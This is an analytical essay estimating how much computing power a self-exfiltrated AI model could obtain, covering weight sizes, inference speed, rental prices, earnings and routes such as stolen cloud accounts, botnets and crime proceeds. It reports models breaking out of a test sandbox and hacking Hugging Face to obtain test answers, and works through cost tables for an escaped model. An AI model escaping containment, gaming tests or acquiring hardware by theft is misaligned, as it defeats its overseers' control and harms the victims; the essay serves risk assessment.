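# How much computing power a self-exfiltrated AI could obtain to run copies of itself

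## What a model outside its developer's control would need

Self-exfiltration means that an AI model copies itself onto machines its developer does not control. It is part of a wider worry about AI systems that spread on their own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR as organizations that see self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. The capability matters because a developer that catches its model misbehaving can turn off its own computers but not those that belong to someone else.

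A model outside its developer's control would start without a datacenter. What it could do next would depend on how much computing power it obtained, which would determine how many copies of it could run at once and how fast each could work.

### Weights and the machines that run them

A trained language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of usually billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Whoever has the file can run the model, but they need a computer that can load the weights into memory and carry out a very large calculation with them, called inference. Each round of the calculation produces one token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word on average. The computer adds that token to the text so far and repeats the calculation to get the next one. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds, and an AI agent working on a task for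 a few hours can take hundreds of thousands.

Ordinary processors can do this arithmetic, but they are too slow to be much use for large models. Developers therefore run their models on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic with very fast memory attached. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, so a mix of hardware is often easiest to describe in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

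Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a model with 122 billion weights on two H100s and one with 27 billion on a single A100, the H100's predecessor. Both were open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably a good deal larger, though their developers do not publish sizes.

The same experiment shows why the weights file is useless without a machine to run it. The researchers counted a replication as successful only once the new copy answered inference requests, so an agent that transferred the weights but failed to start them had not replicated. In some runs, the agent noticed that the weights were public and downloaded them onto the new machine instead of transferring its own copy, but it still had to obtain the machine.

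A working agent also needs inference software, which loads the weights and answers requests, and a scaffolding program, which passes the model's chosen actions to a computer and returns the results. Both are small and easy to copy compared with the weights, and free versions exist, so they hardly affect the estimate.

### Breaking out and leaving

The word "escape" covers several kinds of event, which headlines in 2026 mixed together. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #78* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that a day before this admission, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release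 model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

*AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, an explainer for people who have never used an AI agent, describes how the models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them in a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to everything around it. The models used a previously unknown security flaw to get out, then worked their way across OpenAI's internal systems until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face probably had the answers to the test and broke into its servers to get them.

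The attack was alarming, but the attacking models' weights never left the machines where the test had started them. The models therefore had only the computing power the test supplied, and shutting down the test would have shut them down too. The explainer attributes much of the public confusion to people who hear "escape" and picture an AI that copies itself to other servers and runs there independently.

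*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) offers a better vocabulary, dividing the activity into four types. Breaking in is gaining unauthorized access to someone else's system, which human criminals do every day. Breaking out is getting past the containment around the AI itself. Both had happened by the time Sourbut wrote, on October 9, 2026. The other two, full escape (which includes self-exfiltration) and insider infiltration, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

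Nothing had contradicted this by the end of November. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four categories: an AI that exploited its containment (the OpenAI case), a badly configured evaluation at Anthropic, a flaw in how a coding tool trusted its host computer, and a controlled study. None involved a model running on hardware it had found for itself. The closest case is the Palisade experiment, in which open-weight models copied themselves from machine to machine, but the researchers had supplied the machines and told the models to do it.

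A model could also run without permission inside the developer's lab. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes weights that run on outside hardware from a rogue deployment inside the lab, where the model uses the developer's own machines without the developer's safeguards. A rogue deployment inside the lab could use as much of some of the world's best hardware as it could without being noticed, while an exfiltrated model would start with no computing power and have to obtain all of it.

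### Where the question comes from

The idea of measuring what a model could manage on the outside goes back at least to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from METR, which had until then gone by the name ARC Evals. They defined a cluster of abilities, "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

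- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself
- recognize when a strategy is failing and try another

The list deliberately omits getting the weights out of the lab, so that the threshold still bounds the risk after someone has leaked or stolen them. The model then does not have to defeat the lab's security, and the people who hold the file can fine-tune it (train it further) to bring out abilities that did not appear in the developer's own tests. If the definition had required escape, a model that could do everything except break out would have passed as safe, and that result would no longer have held once someone else took the weights out.

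I think of the resulting split as the most useful thing in the definition.

 Whether the weights get out is a question about one lab's security. What the model can run once it is out is a question about hardware, money and everybody else's security, and the answer is much the same whether the model copied itself or an employee leaked the file. (A thief who already owns a datacenter is a different matter.)

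Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time, and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest. The tasks barely tested whether an agent could obtain hardware. In one, the agent had to install a small open model on a rented server, but the testers provided the cloud account. Kinniment and colleagues also asked what a system might accomplish "with years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies", but they did not derive those figures from a count of machines.

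Later work also addressed this threat, including a 2024 METR post on "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, the post treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Developers, however, gave autonomous replication less weight in their own rules over time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, at first listed it as a trigger for stricter protection. The 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from its capability thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Whether these changes were reasonable depends partly on how many copies of itself a replicating model could run.

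### Speed and number

"A million copies" is ambiguous unless we define some terms. An instance is one full set of the model's weights, loaded on hardware and ready to run. A copy is one stream of work, such as an agent pursuing a single task. One instance can run many copies at once through batching, in which the hardware processes many streams together. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy produces. Parallel copies are those working at the same time.

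Serving more copies at once in larger batches raises a server's total output but usually slows each copy down. With invented numbers, a server with eight accelerators that holds one instance of a large model might serve 10 copies at 100 tokens per second each, for a total of 1,000 tokens per second, or 40 copies at 50 tokens per second each, for a total of 2,000.

If the server has a single job of 1.8 million tokens, each depending on the ones before, a copy running at 50 tokens per second takes 10 hours, and the other 39 copies cannot speed it up. A copy running at 100 tokens per second takes five hours. But if there are 40 separate jobs of that size, the 40 slower copies finish them all in 10 hours, while the 10 faster copies need four rounds of five hours, or 20 hours in total.

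Agents often work sequentially, with each step depending on the result of the last. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the model chose an action, the scaffolding carried it out, and the model saw the result before choosing again. Running a thousand extra copies does not finish such a task sooner unless the task can be divided into parts. Kinniment and colleagues also listed increasing the number of copies and speeding up their computations as separate things that escaped copies might spend resources on.

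### Counting copies

The number of copies running, on average, follows from three quantities:

copies = hardware held × share of time usable × copies served per unit of hardware

If a model has 800 accelerators, can use them 60% of the time, and runs five copies on each (the 40-copy setting above, spread over eight accelerators), it can run 800 × 0.6 × 5 = 2,400 copies. At the faster setting, with 1.25 copies per accelerator, it can run 600. A count of copies therefore means little unless the serial speed is also given.

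The formula also gives a first estimate of the hardware that "thousands or millions" of copies would need. At five copies per accelerator and perfect availability, a thousand copies need 200 accelerators, or 25 servers of the kind described, and a million need 200,000 accelerators.

The calculation can mislead in two ways. First, an instance needs a minimum number of accelerators. If it needs eight, seven cannot run a copy unless the model can be shrunk or spread over several machines. Second, the result is an average. A 60% share could mean that 480 of the 800 accelerators are always running, or that all 800 run for about 14 hours a day and then stop together. The second case is much worse for a long job.

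A model could obtain hardware by four routes, and the weakest term in the formula differs between them. It could combine routes, for example by renting machines with stolen money, and a human accomplice could help with any of them.

- Rental from cloud companies and smaller providers. The accelerators are good and available nearly all the time while someone pays the bill. Money limits the amount, along with the provider's willingness to keep the customer.
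- Purchase. No provider can close the account, but somebody has to receive the machines, house them and supply the power, so the amount of hardware held grows slowly.
- Theft of server capacity, through other people's cloud accounts or servers. The hardware costs the model nothing, though most servers contain no accelerators. The share of time usable depends on the holding time, which is how long the machine stays usable before its owner takes it back or it is lost in some other way.
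- Compromised consumer devices, which under a single controller form a botnet. There can be a great many of them, but people switch them off, and most have far too little memory for a large model. Taken one at a time, the number of copies each can serve is often zero.

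## Hardware needed for one copy, and how fast it runs

The number of copies a piece of hardware can run depends mostly on the accelerator's memory. The memory's size determines whether a model fits, and its bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from it, limits how fast the model runs. Simple arithmetic gives both limits, and the measurements published by late 2026 were enough to show how far real systems fall below them.

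### Fitting the weights into memory

The learned numbers in a weights file also go by the name of parameters, and the memory they take up is a simple product:

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Many developers release their models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB for its weights. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB, so the weights fit but leave little room for anything else. Quantization rounds each parameter more coarsely so that it takes fewer bits to store. At 8 bits, the same weights need only 27 GB. vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a setup guide for a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists two accelerators for the 16-bit version and one for the 8-bit version.

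The savings matter more for bigger models. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives the sizes of its three versions as 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits. Half a byte per parameter would come to only 550 GB, but 4-bit files are generally larger than that because they also store the scaling factors that map the rounded values back to their original range, and because developers often leave the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

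Rounding reduces quality somewhat, though at 4 bits the loss is often small enough for developers to accept. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, publishes its Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models with 4-bit weights by default, according to *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a benchmark report from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware. Four bits is therefore a fair assumption for a model that has to save memory.

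A mixture-of-experts design reduces how much of a model must be read from memory for each token, but not the memory needed to hold the model. In a dense model, every parameter helps produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its large layers into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a built-in router selects a few of them for each token. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* reports that every major open-weight frontier model in 2025 and 2026 has this design. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Ergo uses 55 billion, from 8 of its 256 experts plus one that is always on.

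The idle experts must stay in memory because the next token may use them. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters has more effect on speed. This makes it harder for a self-exfiltrated model to find suitable machines. Kimi K2.6, for example, does about as much arithmetic per token as a 32-billion-parameter dense model, which would fit on one accelerator, but it needs enough memory for a trillion parameters.

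### Memory for each copy's context

Each copy also needs working memory for its context, the text it is working from. For every token in that text the accelerator keeps some intermediate results, so that it does not have to process the whole text again each time it adds a token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "keys" and "values". A key helps the model find an earlier token that bears on the current one, and a value holds what the model then retrieves from it. In the usual design the size is

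context memory per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the heads are units that look back over the text in parallel, and the 2 covers keys and values. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, supplies the numbers for Qwen3.6-27B. Of its 64 layers only 16 keep a full record of the text, and the rest keep a summary of fixed size. Those 16 layers have four key-value heads of size 256. At one byte per number, that makes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 bytes, or about 33 KB per token. A copy with 100,000 tokens of context takes up 3.3 GB, and one at the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens takes up 8.6 GB. An 80 GB A100 with 27 GB of weights on it could hold about 15 copies at 100,000 tokens each.

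Older designs needed much more memory for context. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on inference speed, puts the context memory of Llama-405B, a dense model from 2024, at 15.75 GB for one user with 64,000 tokens and 504 GB for 32 such users. Kimi K2.6 compresses its context memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates that each copy needs about 265 MB at 8,500 tokens, which scales to about 2 GB at 64,000. That is roughly an eighth of Llama-405B's figure, even though Kimi K2.6 has more than twice as many parameters.

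Quantization can also shrink the context memory. *FOSCAR* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model whose context memory used 2 bits per number instead of 16. The model's score on a set of hard science questions went from 56.4% to 55.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With 100,000-token inputs, most of which the server had already processed, peak output on an H100 rose from 115 tokens per second to 487, partly because more copies fit in memory at once.

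### Three reference models

Three sizes cover most of the plausible range.

| Reference model | Parameters | Weights | Minimum practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27 billion, dense | 27 GB at 8 bits | One A100 or H100 |
| Large | About 1 trillion, mixture-of-experts | About 500 GB at 4 bits | One server with eight H200s or newer |
| Very large | About 10 trillion (a guess) | 5 TB at 4 bits | Nine or more servers with eight H100s each |

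The small model stands for Qwen3.6-27B and others like it, the same size as one that Air and colleagues used in their replication experiment.

Kimi K2.6 is the best-measured example of the large model. Its weights take up most of the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. *You don't need long context* (2026) used sixteen H100s to serve Kimi K2.6 with room for its longest contexts. SemiAnalysis found that the model needs all eight GPUs in a server of H200s, a later version of the H100 with 141 GB each. The model needs only four B200s, the next generation, which have 180 GB each.

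A model of this size can be quite capable. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.5, a leading closed model of the previous generation, and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model of the current generation. These are the developer's own tests, so the results may favor Ergo.

The best open-weight model is already too large for this category, however. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on December 3, with a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the top American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models. Moonshot, the developer of K3.1 Pro, describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China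 reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At 4 bits each, that many parameters take up about 1.4 TB. A server with eight H200s has too little memory, at 1.13 TB, and one with eight B200s has 1.44 TB, which would leave almost nothing for contexts. Running K3.1 Pro comfortably on one server requires eight B300s, a newer chip with more memory.

Frontier labs' closed models matter most here, but the labs do not publish their sizes, so there is only indirect evidence. Epoch AI tried to infer size from prices. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. If half of OpenAI's price is margin and Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost (both guesses), GPT-5.5 is nearly four times as expensive to serve, which suggests it is a significantly larger model.

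The 5 TB figure for the very large model is even less well supported, because it comes from a commenter on an online forum who suggested it as a possibility without deriving it. At half a byte per parameter, it implies 10 trillion parameters. Eight servers with eight H100s each have 5.12 TB of memory in total, which would hold the weights but leave no useful room for contexts, so the model would need at least nine. Five H200 servers would also be enough. The figure is best treated as a pessimistic case for the escaped model, not as an estimate of any particular system.

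### The ceiling on speed

To produce a token, a model has to run its calculation through all of its active weights, and the accelerator has to read them from memory to do so. It then has to read them all again for the next token, because its arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of the model at a time. Hence

tokens per second for one copy ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the A100's memory bandwidth as 2,039 GB per second. At that rate, reading the small reference model's 27 GB of weights takes at least 13 milliseconds for each token, so one copy on an A100 can produce at most about 75 tokens per second.

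More arithmetic power would not speed up a single copy, because most of the chip is already idle, waiting for data from memory. In an example from *Human-Less LLM Serving*, an A100 runs a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Its memory bandwidth limits a single copy to about 145 tokens per second, while its arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000.

Using fewer bits per weight makes the model run faster because there is less data to read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model on a B200 could reach at most 57 tokens per second at 16 bits and 229 at 4 bits. This fourfold gain comes from software alone and is about as large as the increase in bandwidth from the A100 to the B200.

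Generating each token with Kimi K2.6 requires reading 16 GB from memory, because it has 32 billion active parameters at 4 bits each. Eight H200s can together read 38.4 TB per second, so one copy could generate at most 2,400 tokens per second. All measured speeds on ordinary servers are far lower.

### Why real speeds are lower

Dense models often reach about half the ceiling set by memory bandwidth, or somewhat less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models after their main training run, lists a 32-billion-parameter dense model at about 46 tokens per second on one H100 at 8 bits. The H100's bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second would allow 105. It also lists a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, at about 155 tokens per second. That is more than three times as fast as the dense model, but only about 14% of the mixture-of-experts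 model's ceiling of 1,100.

The difference suggests that much of the lost time doesn't depend on the amount of data. For each token, the accelerator has to launch many small operations layer by layer, and accelerators that share a model have to exchange results at each layer. These delays hardly shrink when there are fewer weights to read. Epoch AI fitted a simple model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 and estimated that systems used 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays. Those fixed delays alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast memory.

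Smaller losses also reduce speed. The accelerator has to read the context memory as well as the weights, so a copy slows down as its text grows. Memory runs slightly below its advertised speed. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) measured 4.44 TB per second on an H200, whose data sheet lists 4.8.

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) ran single copies of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia accelerators, whose bandwidths ranged from 300 to 3,350 GB per second. The study found that tokens from a single copy cost more as bandwidth increased, contrary to the usual assumption. Older hardware may therefore be better value for running one copy of a small model.

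If the small reference model reaches the same fraction of its maximum possible speed as the 32-billion-parameter model did, one copy on an A100 runs at a little over 30 tokens per second.

### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding gets around part of the limit. A small, fast draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Because this pass reads the main model's weights only once, it takes little longer than producing a single token. The main model keeps the predictions up to the first one that differs from what it would have produced, and drafting resumes from there. Done properly, this does not lower the quality of the text, because the main model checks every token.

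The gain from drafting depends on how predictable the text is. In *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026), a single copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 produced 148 tokens per second without drafting. With one existing drafting method, it reached 1,046 on mathematics problems but only 442 on open-ended conversation, about three times as fast as without drafting. *SpecOPD* (2026) tested a model the size of the small reference model, Qwen3.8-27B, and got about five tokens per pass on standard tasks. Epoch AI also assumes a threefold gain for a state-of-the-art setup, which would raise the small model's speed on an A100 from 30 to about 100 tokens per second.

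Drafting uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps less on a busy server. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that drafting raised throughput by only 23% to 30% when one server of B200s ran 32 copies of a 688-billion-parameter model at once. The server also spent part of its time processing the input text, which drafting does not speed up.

### Serving many copies together

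Batching puts the idle arithmetic to use in another way. The accelerator reads a block of weights and applies it to the next token of every copy, not just one, before it moves on to the next block. When it has been through all the layers, each copy has a new token and the round starts again. The copies share the cost of reading the weights, but each one has its own context memory, which the accelerator must read separately. The shortest possible time for a round is therefore

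time per round = (weights + copies × context memory per copy) ÷ bandwidth

Suppose that each copy of the small model has 30,000 tokens of context, which take up about 1 GB. On an A100 the formula gives these ceilings:

| Copies | Data read per round | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 GB | 73 | 73 |
| 10 | 37 GB | 55 | 551 |
| 40 | 67 GB | 30 | 1,217 |

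Running 10 copies instead of one slows each copy by a quarter but raises their combined speed more than sevenfold. When the number rises from 10 to 40, each copy loses almost half of its remaining speed, and the combined speed little more than doubles. The table could not continue much further, because 40 copies nearly fill the accelerator's memory.

As more copies run on the same hardware, its arithmetic units eventually reach their limit, even if memory is still free. Beyond that point, adding copies slows them all down without increasing their total output. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6, running on a rack of 72 linked accelerators, reaches this point at about 870 copies if each has a context of around 8,000 tokens, and at 130 copies if each has 25,000.

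*Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) ran a quantized model of about 70 billion parameters on one mid-range datacenter card. As the number of copies increased from 1 to 16, total output rose from 16 to 128 tokens per second, while the speed of the slower copies fell from 17 to 8 tokens per second. At 24 copies, total output dropped to 121, and some requests waited 37 seconds for their first token.

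Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching the first few copies, because different copies use different experts. Kimi K2.6 selects 8 of 385 in each layer. If the choices were random, four copies would use about 8% of the experts in a round, and 32 copies would use about half. The accelerators would then read about six times as many expert weights for eight times as many copies, so much of the saving from batching comes only when the batch is large enough to use most of the model.

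### What one server delivers

SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K2.5 on single eight-accelerator servers in May 2026, and the results also apply to K2.6, which has the same architecture. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and all the weights were at 4 bits. In the table, the B200 figures for eight or more copies are twice the results for four accelerators, because one server fits two four-accelerator instances.

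| Copies on the server | Eight H200s: tokens per second, each | Total | Eight B200s: tokens per second, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 365 | 126 | 502 |
| 8 | 70 | 562 | 111 | 889 |
| 16 | 47 | 746 | 91 | 1,451 |
| 32 | 29 | 924 | 67 | 2,157 |
| 64 | 17 | 1,067 | 47 | 2,997 |
| 128 | not measured | – | 32 | 4,120 |

If each copy of the large model runs at about 90 tokens per second, one H200 server supports 4 copies and one B200 server supports 16. At about 30 tokens per second, they support 32 and 128. On the H200 server, a sequential job of 1.8 million tokens would take 5.5 hours at the higher speed and 17 hours at the lower one.

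The H200 results agree well with the bandwidth arithmetic. With four copies, the server reads at most four sets of active weights per round, or 64 GB. That takes just under 6 milliseconds at Epoch AI's 30% efficiency, and the fixed delay adds 5, for a total of about 11 milliseconds, or 90 tokens per second. Epoch AI fitted its numbers to runs from the same benchmark project, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Comparing the two chips is more informative. With the same software and number format, the B200s produced 1.70 times as much output as the H200s at equal speed per copy, and they have 1.67 times the bandwidth.

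Most of the B200's remaining advantage comes from calculating directly with 4-bit numbers. The H200 can store weights at 4 bits but has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. A thousand accelerators could run 4,000 or 16,000 copies at 30 tokens per second, depending on their generation.

Software can affect speed as much as the chip does. SemiAnalysis also reports that throughput for Kimi K2.5 on a competing AMD accelerator rose 7.7-fold in 25 days after a fix to vLLM, a free inference program. Anyone can download such fixes, so an escaped model would benefit from them, although it would have to set up the software properly to match a professional benchmark.

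More seriously, requests with 8,000 tokens of input may not resemble the work of an agent, which might carry 100,000 tokens or more from step to step. The difficulty is processing that much text, not storing it, since 100,000 tokens for each of 32 copies of Kimi K2.6 would take up only about 100 GB of memory. The server in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* handled 20,300 tokens per second with 4-bit weights when each request had 120,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Almost all of those tokens were input, so the output was about 170 tokens per second, or about five for each of the 32 copies.

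An agent can avoid most of this processing because its context grows mainly at the end. The server can keep the context memory from the previous step and process only what is new. Output speed depends heavily on how much it can reuse. In the *FOSCAR* test, peak output on the H100 fell from 487 to 337 tokens per second when the server had to process 5% of each input afresh instead of 1%.

With good reuse, agent workloads seem to run about as well as the short requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) replayed recorded traffic, with prompts of up to 150,000 tokens, on Beam, an open-weight model with an estimated half a trillion parameters. Four B300s served 64 sessions at a median of 51 tokens per second each, so a full server of eight could run two instances and serve 128 sessions. With all eight GPUs running one instance, the 64 sessions ran at 79 tokens per second. Kimi K2.6 on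 B200s would do somewhat worse, because it is about twice the size of Beam and the B200 is an older GPU. But the result is good evidence that a single server can run agents with long contexts.

A copy can run faster when it has the hardware to itself. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a run where a single copy of Kimi K3 on B300s worked through a recorded coding task at 220 tokens per second. Commercial services are faster still, with Amazon serving Ergo at over 400 tokens per second and a mode in limited preview reaching 2,200. Larger linked systems also produce more per accelerator. SemiAnalysis found that a 72-accelerator rack running Kimi K2.5 reached about three times the peak output per accelerator of an eight-accelerator server.

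The speed of the very large model can only be estimated. If it activates the same share of its parameters as Kimi K2.6, it must read ten times as much data from memory for each token. Nine H100 servers have about six times the memory bandwidth of one H200 server, so they might support 15 to 20 copies at 30 tokens per second if communication between the servers added no delay. The number of copies could easily be several times higher or lower if the model activates a different share of its parameters.

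## Renting and buying capacity

The rental price and the number of copies that share each machine determine how many copies an escaped model could afford to run on rented accelerators. Whether it could keep them running depends on how much they earn and whether providers accept its payments.

### Rental prices in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the implied market price of renting one GPU for an hour was $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The older A100 costs less than half as much as an H100. One provider listed it at $1.35 an hour in October (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026).

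These figures fall in the middle of a wide range. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour and as much as $12.29, with Google charging about $11.06 per accelerator for a server of eight. Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time cost $5.97 per accelerator-hour in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page last updated that month. Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised H100 rate was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transactions with smaller cloud companies was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

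The H200 figure is the least reliable. The chip's implied price rose 14.7% in the last week of November, and Mills gives a price of $3.62 for a version of the chip seven weeks earlier, so any cost based on H200s could be off by a factor of two.

H100 rental prices have changed little for a year and a half. The composite in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and was $2.80 in March 2026. Newer chips have become more expensive. The B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months on one index, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary.

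### Cost per copy

An hour of one copy's work costs

cost per copy-hour = price per accelerator-hour × accelerators per instance ÷ copies per instance

An instance of the large reference model needs four B200s and can serve 64 copies at about 32 tokens per second each. At $9.52 per B200-hour, each copy costs $9.52 × 4 ÷ 64, or about $0.60 per hour. With only eight copies on the same hardware, each runs at 91 tokens per second and costs $4.76 per hour. The table applies the same calculation to all three models, using the speeds worked out earlier and counting whole servers for the large one.

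| Model and hardware | Rent per hour | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Cost per copy-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one A100 | $1.35 | 1 | about 30 | $1.35 |
| Small, one A100 | $1.35 | 10 | about 24 | $0.14 |
| Large, eight H200s | $55.04 | 4 | 91 | $13.76 |
| Large, eight H200s | $55.04 | 32 | 29 | $1.72 |
| Large, eight B200s | $76.16 | 16 | 91 | $4.76 |
| Large, eight B200s | $76.16 | 128 | 32 | $0.60 |
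| Very large, 72 H100s | $212.40 | 15 to 20 | about 30 | $10.62 to $14.16 |

The speed estimate for 10 copies of the small model assumes that they fall as far short of the memory-bandwidth ceiling as a single copy does. The last row is only as accurate as the guesses about the very large model's size and design.

On B200s, a copy of the large model that runs nearly three times as fast costs eight times as much. At about 30 tokens per second, B200s are cheaper than H200s for running this model, because a B200 server rents for 38% more than an H200 server but serves four times as many copies. B200s would still be cheaper at that speed even if H200s really cost $3.62.

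All of these figures are for full servers. If a server with room for 128 copies runs only 10, each copy costs $7.62 an hour. An escaped model would have to plan its work to fill whole servers, or pay for idle memory.

### When a copy pays for itself

A copy funds itself if it brings in more than it costs. Not every hour earns money, since some copies would have to look for customers, deal with failed payments, or do whatever the model wanted the copies for in the first place. So the condition is

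earnings per paid hour × share of hours that are paid > cost per copy-hour

A copy of the large model costs $0.60 an hour to run, so to break even it would need to earn $0.60 an hour if every hour is paid, or $12 per paid hour if only one hour in 20 is. A copy of the very large model would need at least $10.62 an hour if every hour is paid, or at least $212 per paid hour if only one in 20 is.

A month has about 730 hours, so renting one A100 costs roughly $990 a month, a B200 server $55,600, and the 72 H100s needed for one instance of the very large model $155,000. The next table shows what an AI could rent on different monthly budgets, using the cheaper setting for each model.

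| Monthly budget | Small model | Large model | Very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 copies on one A100 | One server for 13 hours | One instance for under 5 hours |
| $100,000 | About 1,000 copies | 128 copies on one server | One instance for 470 hours |
| $1 million | About 10,000 copies | About 2,200 copies on 17 servers | 90 to 120 copies |
| $10 million | About 100,000 copies | About 23,000 copies on 179 servers | 960 to 1,280 copies |

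To renew the budget each month, a copy of the small model has to earn about $100, a copy of the large model about $430, and a copy of the very large model between $7,800 and $10,300. The first two sums are low compared with human wages but the third is not, though a copy works more than four times as many hours a month as a full-time employee.

The large model cannot run continuously on $1,000 a month, because one full-time B200 server costs about $55,000 a month. A model of that size would have to start with savings, stolen money, hardware it doesn't pay for, or a few hours of rented time that it used very profitably.

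### What agents can earn

An escaped model with low costs may still not make a profit, because its competitors have low costs too. Anyone can rent an open-weight model from a commercial provider or buy a closed model's work from its developer, so an escaped model selling ordinary work can't charge much more than the going rate. Large providers also get about three times the peak output per accelerator by using a 72-accelerator rack, and they can sign longer, cheaper contracts.

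The market has moved against such a seller in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and accelerator rents moved in opposite directions over the year. CFi.CN adds that rents rose and token prices fell, which raises the break-even point for anyone who rents hardware to run models. Running the large model on a full B200 server costs about $5.10 per million output tokens in rent alone, so the seller would need to charge more than that.

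An escaped model could earn more by selling finished work. The best evidence from real jobs is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. The Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total, that human freelancers had already completed for pay. People then judged whether a client would accept the agents' work. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, worth $1,720. Agents have improved a great deal since then and often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so the result is now useful mainly as a lower bound. The test also left out finding clients, winning their trust and collecting payment, which an escaped model would have to do without a legal identity.

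A model willing to commit crimes could draw on more money. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses to online crime, and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted $734 million in ransomware payments. At $667,000 a year for a B200 server, $16.6 billion would rent about 25,000 servers for a year, enough to run 3.2 million copies of the large model, and $734 million would rent about 1,100, enough for 141,000 copies.

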